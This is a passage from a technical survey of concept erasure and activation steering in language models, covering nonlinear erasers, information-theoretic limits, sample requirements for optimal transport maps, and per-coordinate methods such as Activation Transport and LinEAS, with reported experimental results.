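| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |

The covariance step deletes only the two directions in which the class covariances differ most, so matching the covariances exactly might leave less of the concept behind. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, tested the full Gaussian map on final-layer representations of toxic and harmless prompts from Qwen2.5-7B. New classifiers recognised toxic prompts with 71.3% accuracy after the map, compared with 86.8% before it and 50% by chance. An attacker who knows the map can apply its inverse to every vector, which raised accuracy to 84.9%. Inverting a map adds no information, so the first classifiers must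 have missed part of the signal. After a mean-difference shift, accuracy was 99.2%, higher than with no edit. A shift that depends on the label can leave traces of the label, as QLEACE does, which would explain the increase.

### The price of independence

Let X be the original representation, C the concept and Z the edited representation. If no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict C from Z with a lower logistic loss than the best constant guess, then Z and C are statistically independent, meaning that Z has the same distribution for every value of C.

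*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what an independent Z can retain. For a finite set of possible representations, and an edit that depends only on X,

$$I(X;Z)\le H(X\mid C).$$

The left-hand side is the information that Z keeps about X, and the right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely representations, four in each of two classes. X then carries 3 bits, one of which is the class. We can pair each representation in one class with one in the other and give both the same code. The four resulting codes carry 2 bits about X, which is the limit, and no information about the class. Any encoding that keeps more than 2 bits about X must reveal at least the excess about the class.

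The pairing in this example needs no labels because each representation occurs in only one class. Real data can come close to this. Classifiers recognise gender from BERT representations of biographies with 99.4% accuracy, so a flexible network can infer a representation's class and move each class differently. Unlike QLEACE, such an edit cannot add information about the concept.

The limit applies to the number of bits kept, regardless of their use. All 24 ways of pairing the points keep 2 bits, including those that pair a surgeon with a teacher.

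Independence also reduces accuracy on any task that correlates with the concept. Suppose tweets are split evenly between two dialects, and 80% of tweets in one are happy but only 20% in the other. A sentiment classifier that is independent of dialect must label the same share of tweets in each dialect as happy. It therefore gets at least 30% of all tweets wrong, however good the original representation was.

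### Comparing whole distributions

Several recent erasers compare distributions with a kernel, a function that is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. With the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two classes is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(Z_0,Z_0')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Z_1,Z_1')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(Z_0,Z_1),$$

where Z₀ and Z₀′ are independent points from one class, and Z₁ and Z₁′ are independent points from the other. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. If we replaced the kernel with −½‖x − y‖², the same formula would give the squared distance between the class means, so the choice of kernel determines which differences count.

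The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the idea to any pair of variables. For two classes with shares p and 1 − p and one-hot labels, it equals 2p²(1 − p)² times the squared MMD. Minimising either quantity brings the distributions together but, unlike optimal transport, doesn't favour moving points short distances.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to choose an orthogonal projection. The method, LEOPARD, works best when LEACE removes the difference in means first. On BERT representations of biographies, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions reduced accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the same gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

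Keeping 350 dimensions cut the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.156 to 0.104, at a profession accuracy of 72.7%. The Gaussian map had a smaller gap (0.093) and higher accuracy (78.5%) in the Bios experiment of Singh and colleagues, but they predicted professions with a linear classifier, while Saillenfest and Lemberger used a neural network. Like ALF-QLEACE, LEOPARD can remove a difference only by deleting dimensions.

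### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replaced the projection with a series of small neural networks. In round i, an encoder turns its input Xᵢ into Z by minimising

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C)-\tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X)-\tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X_i)-\tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y).$$

The first term removes dependence on the concept, while the others preserve dependence on the original representation X, the current input Xᵢ and, if available, the task label Y. The second step is to find functions of Z that vary closely with X, Xᵢ and Y but have zero covariance with the concept. The values of these functions become the input for the next round. Single encoders trained in one go stalled before erasing the concept completely.

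With a Gaussian kernel, an HSIC of exactly zero implies independence. But no theorem guarantees that training will bring HSIC to zero, and the method estimates it from finite samples with an approximate kernel.

The experiments used the Bios biographies and two sets of tweets labelled by dialect. Akbari and colleagues tried to recover the erased concept from each edited representation with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. Using several classifiers mattered because in one test the neural networks were at chance while a support vector machine reached about 80%. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so they had failed at first only because the data were hard to train on.

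Under these attacks, the best earlier erasers left accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above chance on unmodified BERT representations, while Obliviator reduced it to chance. On the biographies, reducing gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, but reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 of the total 483 seconds. Erasure cut the gap in true positive rates from 0.157 to 0.046, but it also removed a lot of other information. In a later comparison by Simai and colleagues, when Obliviator had reduced gender accuracy to near chance, profession accuracy was only about 56%, or 61% if Obliviator had profession labels during training.

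Another experiment varied the correlation between dialect and sentiment. In balanced data, lowering dialect accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad tweets were in the other, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to biased estimates of dependence. The example above suggests a simpler reason, which is that even a perfect eraser must discard much of the information about sentiment when sentiment and dialect are this correlated.

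With DeepSeek representations and profession labels, fully erasing gender only slightly reduced accuracy at predicting profession. The researchers conclude that the trade-off may reflect what a particular model has learned rather than a real-world link. That can only be part of the explanation, because some loss is unavoidable whenever professions have different shares of women.

### MANCE

MANCE edits each representation in small steps and tries to keep it close to natural ones. A round has three steps:

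1. Use a neural network trained to predict the concept, and compute the direction in which its prediction changes fastest at each point.
2. Find the point's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations. Keep only the part of the direction that lies along their main directions of variation, giving more weight to those with more variation.
3. Reduce the point's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

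The method runs for 60 rounds and trains a new network every eight rounds. It relies on the hypothesis that natural representations lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface (a manifold), and that moving along this surface damages other concepts less. It does not formally guarantee erasure. MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ adds the covariance step.

Avitan and colleagues compared methods under a limit on how far accuracy on a second, control concept could fall, such as profession when erasing gender. With a limit of five percentage points, the new classifier's accuracy was on average 18.6 points above chance after LEACE, 8.9 after LEACE and the covariance step, 4.0 after Obliviator and 1.8 after MANCE. MANCE++ brought it to chance on average and stayed within the limit in 38 of 39 settings. The researchers also erased 40 facial attributes from image representations, using the five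 most correlated attributes as controls. MANCE++ stayed within a three-point limit for 34 attributes, compared with 15 for Obliviator.

These figures are probably optimistic. The attacker was one small neural network, similar to those that MANCE learns to defeat, and the Obliviator experiments show how misleading such a test can be. Each method's figure also comes from the round with the least leakage on the test data.

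The evidence for the manifold hypothesis is even weaker. A version without the manifold constraint left accuracy 10 points above chance, but it also removed the limit on how far each point could move. It used MANCE's average step multiplier, which does not correspond to a fixed distance. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of staying near the manifold.

### An encoder and decoder

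Simai and colleagues preserve information by requiring a second network to reconstruct the input. An encoder e turns x into a code, and a decoder d receives the code and the concept label c. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-d(e(x),c)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),c).$$

The decoder has the label, so the code doesn't need to contain it. Erasing the concept from a new input requires only the encoder, which doesn't use the label. To steer, one decodes the same code with a different label c′.

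Their main theorem assumes that X = f(U, C), where U contains everything except the concept, U and C are independent, and f never gives two different pairs the same representation. If reconstruction is perfect and Z = e(X) is independent of C, then Z keeps as much information as any independent code can. The proof is short. Because Z is a function of X and independent of C,

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid Z,C),$$

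and perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. The code therefore reaches the limit from *Fundamental Limits*. The theorem describes an ideal solution and does not show that training finds it. Biographies also violate its assumptions, because profession and gender are correlated.

On BERT representations of biographies, the method reduced gender accuracy to 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%, which was 13 points higher than with Obliviator using profession labels. It also outperformed Obliviator on GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama representations, although gender accuracy for Llama was still 63%. The classifiers used to recover gender were neural networks with five hidden layers, each trained three times. Other classifiers, including a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, recognised gender in the BERT biographies with at most 56.8% accuracy.

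A direct test for independence still found traces of the concept. For the tweets, the researchers ran the test on 20 separate samples at each of two sizes. It never detected dependence between code and dialect with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it did so in 13 samples from one dataset and 10 from the other.

### Exact counterfactuals

Simai and colleagues correctly point out that affine and distributional maps rely on population statistics and "do not guarantee exact counterfactual recovery", but their own training objective has the same problem.

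If the source and target distributions do not overlap, any invertible map T that turns the source into the target can define an encoder and decoder. The encoder leaves source points in place and applies T⁻¹ to target points, and the decoder applies T when its label is the target concept. The code then has the same distribution for both classes, and reconstruction is perfect. If we add a coordinate that identifies the class to the earlier example of opposite correlations, the Gaussian map, the flip and the quarter turn all reach the optimum, so the objective does not determine which one is learned.

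The theorem on exact steering excludes this ambiguity by assuming that no rearrangement of the values of U leaves its distribution unchanged. The assumption holds if U has finitely many values, each with a different probability. But in that case only one map turns one class's distribution into the other's, so any exact transport map also gives the right counterfactual. A continuous U never satisfies the assumption. For example, rotating a round Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged.

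The method can still work when the assumption fails. In a simulation with a Gaussian U, where the true counterfactuals were known, its mean squared error was 0.011, compared with 1.53 for leaving the points unchanged. This may be because neural networks favour the simplest solution. The simulation did not compare the method with an affine map, although a mean-difference shift would have converted seven of the 16 coordinates exactly, because they consisted of U itself and a fixed code for the concept.

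The researchers compared the methods on real biographies, where the true counterfactuals are unknown. They moved women's representations towards men's and tested the edited representations with a profession classifier trained on unedited data. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and the typical gap in true positive rates.

| Method | BERT accuracy | BERT gap | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek gap | Llama accuracy | Llama gap |
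|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference shift | 78.2% | 0.109 | 84.2% | 0.115 | 82.3% | 0.100 |
| Gaussian map | 74.0% | 0.154 | 78.1% | 0.178 | 77.1% | 0.141 |
| Encoder–decoder | 78.2% | 0.105 | 83.7% | 0.110 | 81.8% | 0.097 |

The encoder–decoder was hardly better than the shift, and the Gaussian map was clearly worse than both. Singh and colleagues had found that the Gaussian map did better than the shift, but they retrained the classifier after the edit. A fixed classifier cannot adapt when the Gaussian map's matrix rescales the directions the classifier uses.

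In text generation, the encoder–decoder had a small advantage over the Gaussian map. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B's final-layer vector with the decoder's output at every step produced unusable text because reconstruction errors accumulated, so Simai and colleagues instead added to the vector only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the harmless and toxic labels. They compared methods at strengths that kept the text about equally close to the prompt's topic. At moderate strength, average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074 with the encoder–decoder and to 0.078 with the Gaussian map, with perplexities of 3.81 and 3.94. At the highest strength, both reached 0.018, but the encoder–decoder's text was more fluent, with a perplexity of 6.86 versus 7.66.

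## How much data a transport map needs

Researchers have only n examples from each of the source and target distributions, and a map that fits those examples perfectly may still send new inputs to the wrong place. The n required depends mostly on how flexible the map is. A few hundred examples can be enough to estimate a difference of means, while a full covariance matrix needs many thousands. In the dimensions of a language model, a map of unrestricted shape needs more examples than researchers can collect.

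### Distances between samples

Take n points from a distribution and treat them as a distribution of their own, with equal weights. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, show that in more than four dimensions the W₂ distance between such a sample and its own distribution shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/d}.$$

Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as much data. For d = 4,096, a common width for language models, 2^d has 1,234 digits.

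Placing the points more carefully doesn't help. If a cube with a uniform distribution is divided into 2n small cells, at least n cells contain no sample point, so their mass has to move to points in other cells. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, this argument gives a lower bound of n^(−1/d)/(108d) for every set of n points.

Activations probably don't fill all 4,096 dimensions, and the rate depends on their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which they vary locally. But even with an intrinsic dimension of 20, halving the distance takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much data.

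The maximum mean discrepancy, which several nonlinear erasers use, avoids this problem. For a kernel that never exceeds 1, its expected value between a sample of n points and the distribution they were drawn from is at most 1/√n in any dimension. Chewi and colleagues point out that this is partly because the discrepancy is less sensitive to differences between distributions.

### Smooth maps

Estimating the optimal map T is about as hard as estimating the distance, unless the map is very smooth. Hütter and Rigollet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*, found the minimax rate, which is the best error any method can guarantee across all problems of a given kind. If T has s bounded derivatives, the rate is

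$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat T(x)-T(x)\|^2\;\approx\;n^{-\frac{2s}{2s-2+d}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and never faster than 1/n. They assume that the source has a density on a cube, bounded above and away from zero, and that T never stretches or compresses space by more than a fixed factor.

The proof of the lower bound starts from the map that leaves every point in place. It divides the cube into many cells and adds a tiny disturbance to the map in some of them. No method can tell from n examples which cells contain a disturbance, and the number of cells grows exponentially with d.

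As s falls to 1, the squared error approaches n^(−2/d), the square of the rate for W₂. Extra smoothness greatly reduces the data needed in moderate dimensions. For d = 20, halving the typical distance between the estimated and true destinations takes about a million times as much data when s = 1, 256 times as much when s = 3, and 14 times as much when s = 10. For d = 4,096, the map would need 2,047 bounded derivatives for 16 times as much data to halve that distance. Nobody has shown that maps between activation clouds are close to that smooth.

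One dimension is the exception. Matching sorted samples gives a squared error of order 1/n if both densities on an interval are bounded above and away from zero. Methods that move each coordinate separately rely on this.

### Entropic maps

Entropic regularisation makes the problem easier by blurring the plan. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\alpha\otimes\beta),$$

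where the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the plan π is from sending every source point to the whole target in proportion. A larger ε gives a blurrier plan. For samples, Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the solution by rescaling the rows and columns of a table in turn until both have the right sums.

Pooladian and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Entropic estimation of optimal transport maps*, turn the plan into a map by sending each point to the average of its destinations:

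$$T_\varepsilon(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad w_i(x)\propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{g_i-\tfrac12\|x-y_i\|^2}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Sinkhorn's algorithm supplies one number g_i for each target example y_i, so the formula also works for new inputs.

The averaging biases the map towards the target mean. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the optimal map is 3 + 2x. With unlimited data and ε = 1, the entropic map is about 3 + 1.56x, so the output has a standard deviation of 1.56 instead of 2. As ε grows, the map's outputs all approach 3.

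The map also loses information in high dimensions, because every output is a weighted average of target examples. With 500 examples, all outputs lie in a flat region of at most 499 dimensions, so in a 4,096-dimensional layer the map discards whatever the original vector contained in the other 3,597 directions.

Reducing ε as n grows slowly removes the blur. In high dimensions and with little smoothness, Pooladian and Niles-Weed prove a squared error of about n^(−1/d), whereas the best possible rate is about n^(−2/d). In simulations, their method still competed well with estimators that take longer to compute.

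If ε stays fixed, the error falls much faster. Chewi and colleagues prove that the squared error is then of order 1/n in any dimension. However, this error is measured against the blurred map, and the constant in their bound grows exponentially in 1/ε. For clouds within distance 1 of the origin, the bound contains the factor e^(14/ε), which is about 1.2 million at ε = 1 and 1.4 trillion at ε = 0.5. The true error may be far smaller than the bound, but sharper maps, which have smaller ε, still need more data.

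### The Gaussian map and effective rank

Restricting the map to an affine one removes the exponential dependence on dimension. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, studied the Gaussian map computed from sample means and covariances. They assume that the clouds have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. With n examples of each class, and leaving out terms for unlucky samples, their Theorem 1 gives

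$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat T(x)-T(x)\|\;\le\;C\,\sqrt{r(S)}\;\sqrt{\frac{\max\{r(S),\,r(R)\}}{n}},\qquad r(S)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}S}{\lambda_{\max}(S)} .$$

The effective rank r is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. It equals the dimension d if the variance is the same in every direction. If one direction has variance 100 and the other 4,095 each have variance 1, r is only about 42.

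Quadrupling the data halves this bound in any dimension. Only the exponent of the rate is independent of dimension, although Flamary and colleagues call the rate itself "dimension-free". Their theorem assumes that all variances lie between two fixed constants, so the effective rank grows in proportion to the dimension d. The error relative to the typical length of a vector is then about √(d/n), so keeping it constant requires an amount of data proportional to d.

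Estimation can be hard even when the effective rank is low. A low effective rank usually means that many directions have little variance, and the Gaussian map divides by the source's spread in every direction, so a small error in a small variance can become a large error in the map. The theorem treats the smallest variance as fixed, so its constant may be large when that variance is small.

The fast rate also applies only to estimating the Gaussian map. If the optimal map is not affine, more data brings the estimate closer to a map that still does not produce the target distribution.

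### An example in 4,096 dimensions

A mean in 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 entries, and a covariance matrix has 8,390,656 distinct ones. With 500 examples per class, the data for each class contain only about two million numbers. The sample covariance has zero variance in at least 3,597 directions, so its inverse square root is undefined. Computing the inverse square root requires at least 4,097 examples per class.

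Slightly more examples than that are still not enough. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that the sample variances along the estimated axes will range from about 0.09 to 2.9 with 8,192 examples, and from about 0.5 to 1.7 even with 40,960.

Suppose that the source and target have the same Gaussian distribution, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions. The correct map leaves every point in place, so any movement under a fitted map is error. The table gives the typical size of this error for each method. For scale, a typical point is 64 from the centre. The figure for the full Gaussian map is a first-order approximation.

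| Map fitted to two independent samples | 1,000 examples each | 100,000 examples each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference shift | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian map, each coordinate separately | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Full Gaussian map | undefined | 9.2 |
| Optimal one-to-one pairing of the samples | at least 86 | at least 84 |

The pairing does so badly because independent points in this cloud are all about 90 apart, and even the closest of a million pairs are about 86 apart. Real activations have very unequal variances, which would reduce this error. But the example shows why a full Gaussian map can do worse than a shift even when the covariances differ, since its estimation error can add more mismatch than the map removes.

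### Remedies and their biases

Shrinkage replaces a sample covariance Σ̂ with (1 − a)Σ̂ + aI, where I is the identity matrix. The result always has an inverse square root when a > 0. Flamary and colleagues used a = 10⁻⁶ on real images, but a value this small makes the formula computable, not reliable. Suppose that along some shared axis the target examples have variance 1 and the source examples happen to have none. The map then stretches that axis by a factor of 1,000 with a = 10⁻⁶, compared with about 3 with a = 0.1.

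Stronger shrinkage brings the map closer to a plain shift, which it becomes at a = 1. In the bell-curve example, a = 0.5 changes the stretch from 2 to 1.58. The identity matrix also has to be scaled to match the activations, since adding variance 0.1 to a layer where typical variances are 0.001 adds 100 times the typical variance.

Projecting the activations onto their leading principal components reduces the number of covariances to estimate. With 50 components, the covariance matrix has only 1,275 distinct entries, and 500 examples are plenty. But a map fitted this way cannot correct the spread in the remaining directions, and the directions with the most variance may have little to do with the concept. Estimating the mean difference takes few examples in any direction, so one can shift the full vector and correct the covariance only within the chosen components.

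Diagonal covariances need only one variance per coordinate and class, but they leave correlations uncorrected.

Clustering divides each cloud into a few groups and estimates how much mass goes from each source group to each target group. This avoids the exponential rate because a plan between a handful of centres has few entries to estimate. However, the same rule applies to every point in a group, so differences within the group may remain. Fitting a separate covariance to each group makes the shortage of data worse, since splitting 500 examples into five equal groups leaves only 100 for each.

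### Storage and computing time

The table gives the cost of applying each map to one layer with 4,096 dimensions, using two bytes per number.

| Map | Numbers stored | Memory | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference shift | 4,096 | 8 KB | none |
| Scale and shift for each coordinate | 8,192 | 16 KB | 4,096 |
| Gaussian map on 50 components | 211,000 | 0.4 MB | 412,000 |
| Entropic map, 500 target examples | 2.0 million | 4 MB | 4.1 million |
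| Full Gaussian map | 16.8 million | 34 MB | 16.8 million |

Full matrices at all 32 layers of Llama2-7b would add 537 million numbers, about 8% of the model's size, which is noticeable but not prohibitive.

Fitting is also fast. According to Flamary and colleagues, the Gaussian map takes time proportional to (n₁ + n₂)d² + d³, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of source and target examples. With 10,000 of each, that is about 400 billion operations, which a modern graphics processor can finish in seconds.

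Methods that aim at the exact map need more computation. Pooladian and Niles-Weed note that Hütter and Rigollet's estimator is impractical beyond three dimensions because it needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with the dimension d. Other estimators with the best possible rate take time proportional to at least n³, compared with n² for Sinkhorn's algorithm. For steering, though, having too little data is usually a bigger obstacle than having too little computing power.

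### Fitting on one kind of vector and steering another

More examples cannot correct a map fitted to one kind of vector and applied to another. Singh and colleagues, for example, fitted maps to last-token activations and applied them in mid-sentence. Other methods fit a map to activations averaged over all the tokens of a text, then apply it to individual tokens.

Averaging the tokens in each text changes the covariance, but preserves the mean if all texts have the same length. Suppose that along one direction, the texts' underlying averages have variance 1 in the source and 4 in the target, and that in both, individual tokens scatter independently around their text's underlying average with variance 10. Averages over 20 tokens then have variances of 1.5 and 4.5, so a map fitted to them stretches by a factor of 1.73. Individual tokens have variances of 11 and 14, so the correct factor for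 them is only 1.13. Applied to individual source tokens, the fitted map produces a variance of 33 instead of 14. A mean-difference shift avoids this error here because it depends only on the means.

Fitting the map to every token removes this mismatch and provides many more vectors, but tokens from the same text resemble each other. A set of 500 texts with 100 tokens each contains 50,000 vectors but only 500 independent examples of how texts differ.

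### Weighting the examples

A toxic dataset may contain mild or mislabelled comments, and averaging over all of them weakens the concept. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, give more weight to examples that express the concept strongly. They write prompts with two possible completions, only one of which contains the concept. For each training example they then estimate how much extra training on it would make the model favour the completion with the concept. The estimate is

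$$-\,q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

where q is the average normalised gradient of the preference for the concept, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on example z, and G approximates the curvature of the loss. Here λ is a small damping constant. The curvature term gives less weight to changes that would also disturb the model's other predictions.

The score is a sum over layers, so each layer gets its own weights on the examples. These weights are proportional to exp(score/τ), using standardised scores. A high temperature τ gives nearly equal weights, and a low one concentrates the weight on a few examples.

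They added these weights to Activation Transport (AcT) and LinEAS, both of which fit a scale and a shift for each coordinate. In the toxicity test, they fitted the maps to 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments. They used a language model to judge whether the steered models' continuations were toxic, and measured the damage from steering with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

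| Model and method | Toxic, equal weights | Toxic, influence weights | MMLU, equal weights | MMLU, influence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, AcT | 8.3% | 3.1% | 52.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, LinEAS | 9.5% | 1.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AcT | 25.7% | 17.7% | 51.7% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LinEAS | 10.1% | 5.2% | 55.4% | 55.4% |

Without steering, Gemma produced continuations that the judge labeled toxic 34.4% of the time and scored 55.0% on MMLU. Llama's figures were 26.8% and 56.2%. Weighting clearly helped LinEAS here. With AcT, weighting reduced toxicity further but badly damaged the models, especially Llama.

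The results were worse for making the model write about simple objects, such as balloons or churches. With equal weights, AcT raised the share of Llama's texts that were about the chosen object from 3.5% to 25.1%. With influence weights, the share was 2.9%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 39 to about 185,000.

Weighting reduces the effective number of examples, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the scores follow a bell curve, 2,000 examples count as about 740 at τ = 1 but only 37 at τ = 0.5. Dixon and colleagues report that the raw scores have heavy tails, which would reduce the number further. Having fewer effective examples may explain some of the damage. Weighting may also push activations further, in which case raising the steering strength with equal weights could have a similar effect. They compared the methods at full strength and left comparisons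 at equal perplexity to future work.

### Measured effects of sample size

Dixon and colleagues also compared maps fitted to 32 and to 1,024 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They measured the share of probability that the steered model gave to true answers.

| Model and method | No steering | 32 pairs | 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, AcT | 0.336 | 0.396 | 0.400 |
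| Gemma-2-2B, LinEAS | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.353 |
| Gemma-2-2B, weighted AcT | 0.336 | 0.459 | 0.482 |
| Gemma-2-2B, weighted LinEAS | 0.336 | 0.370 | 0.356 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AcT | 0.396 | 0.448 | 0.447 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LinEAS | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weighted AcT | 0.396 | 0.468 | 0.474 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weighted LinEAS | 0.396 | 0.408 | 0.401 |

Using 32 times as much data made almost no difference to the unweighted methods. The test has 817 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.014, and most of the changes are much smaller than that. Weighted AcT improved slightly on this measure, but it became less likely to rank a true answer first.

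This fits the theory for maps that move each coordinate separately. With 32 unpaired, normally distributed examples per class, the estimated scale of a coordinate is typically off by about 18%, which is crude but usable. Braun and colleagues needed a few hundred examples for a stable mean-difference vector, so a steering vector may become useful before its direction is stable. Neither result applies to full covariance matrices. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so even 1,024 pairs would leave the source covariance singular.

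## Moving each coordinate separately: Activation Transport and LinEAS

Maps that move each coordinate separately can work with only a few dozen examples. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) uses such maps to steer language models and image generators. Its method, Activation Transport (AcT), has one version that fits a scale and a shift (Linear-AcT) and another that fits only a shift (Mean-AcT). Fitting the scale hardly changed the results on toxicity and truthfulness, but it made the right steering strength easier to predict when adding a topic to text.

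### Regressing sorted values

In one dimension, optimal transport sends each quantile of the source to the same quantile of the target. Linear-AcT approximates this matching with a straight line. For each coordinate, it takes n values from the source texts and n from the target texts, sorts both lists, and regresses the sorted target values on the sorted source values. If a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values and m_a and m_b are the means, the map is

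$$T(a)=\omega a+c,\qquad \omega=\frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)(b_{(i)}-m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)^2},\qquad c=m_b-\omega m_a .$$

Suppose the source values are 5, 1 and 3 and the target values are 10, 2 and 3. Sorting both lists matches 1 with 2, 3 with 3, and 5 with 10. The regression gives T(a) = 2a − 1, which sends 1, 3 and 5 to 1, 5 and 9.

The slope of the one-dimensional Gaussian map is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Linear-AcT multiplies this ratio by the correlation between the sorted lists. In the example, the ratio is 2.18 and the correlation is 0.92. The correlation is 1 only if one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, so the output usually varies a little less than the target. No other increasing straight-line map brings the output closer to the target in W₂ distance. In the earlier example of a bell curve and a target at −1 and +1, the Gaussian map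 leaves a squared distance of 0.40. Linear-AcT multiplies every value by 0.80 and leaves 0.36.

Rodríguez and colleagues report that a single coordinate's values usually have one peak, but that their spread differs between toxic and harmless text. A straight-line map suits such data. Distributions with several peaks would need a curved map, which the researchers did not study.

Users can choose a strength λ between 0 and 1, as in any partial transport. For Mean-AcT this gives a + λ(m_b − m_a), the same formula as in Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), so the limit of 1 is only a convention. The limit matters more for Linear-AcT, whose slope at strength λ is 1 + λ(ω − 1). If ω = 0.5, a strength of 2 sends every value to the same point, and higher strengths reverse the order of the values.

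### Staying within the observed range

A few hundred texts provide little information about extreme values. When removing a concept such as toxicity, AcT therefore moves only values between the smallest and largest source values in the fitting data, though it moves every value when adding a concept. In a toxicity test on Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT worsened the model's predictions of Wikipedia text more without the range restriction.

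The restriction creates a jump at each end of the range. In the example above, 5 goes to 9, but 5.1 stays at 5.1. The restriction may also leave many values unsteered, because AcT fits its maps to activations averaged over each text's tokens, and individual tokens vary more than these averages. In the earlier example, the averages had variance 1.5 and individual tokens had variance 11. If both follow bell curves, the range of averages from 500 texts would exclude about a quarter of the token values.

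Averaging over tokens still worked better than the alternatives. With maps fitted to last-token activations, Linear-AcT reduced the share of toxic continuations from Gemma2-2B to 0.47%, but accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 53.1% to 48.5%. With averages, toxicity was 0.70% and MMLU accuracy was 51.9%. Taking each coordinate's smallest or largest value over the text gave higher toxicity and lower accuracy than either averaging or using the last token.

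### Fitting one layer after another

Like concept scrubbing with LEACE, AcT fits its maps one layer at a time, running the texts through the model again with the earlier maps in place.

Fitting the layers sequentially was slightly better than fitting them all at once. For Gemma2-2B, it reduced toxicity from 0.65% to 0.56% with Linear-AcT and from 0.62% to 0.54% with Mean-AcT. For Llama3-8B, the reductions were 0.03 and 0.02 percentage points. All of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

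One possible reason is that the published definition applies the earlier maps to both the source and target texts. Suppose a coordinate passes unchanged from one layer to the next, with a source mean of 0 and a target mean of 3. The first layer's map adds 3, which moves the source mean to 3 and the target mean to 6. The gap is still 3, so the next layer's map adds another 3, and the source mean ends up at 6. If the target texts were left unsteered, the two means would match after the first map, and the second would add nothing.

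### Earlier methods as special cases

Rodríguez and colleagues point out that many steering methods have the form ωa + c. Detzero replaces individual neurons' values with a constant, and AURA shrinks the values of neurons that detect toxicity. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

| Method | Scale ω | Shift c at full strength |
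|---|---|---|
| Detzero | 0 | Target mean |
| AURA | Lower for neurons that detect toxicity better | 0 |
| Activation Addition | 1 | Difference between two prompts |
| ITI-C | 1 | Direction from a linear classifier |
| CAA, ITI-M, Mean-AcT | 1 | Difference of means |
| Linear-AcT | Regression slope | Regression intercept |

Not all of these methods are transport maps, even though they share a form. The difference-of-means methods match the target mean, but AURA and ITI-C generally match neither the mean nor the spread. The methods also differ in which layers they change and which tokens they use for fitting, so two methods in the same row of the table can perform very differently.

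### What separate maps leave unchanged

Like adaptive instance normalisation in image style transfer, Linear-AcT cannot change the correlations between coordinates, so it does nothing in the earlier example of two clouds with opposite correlations.

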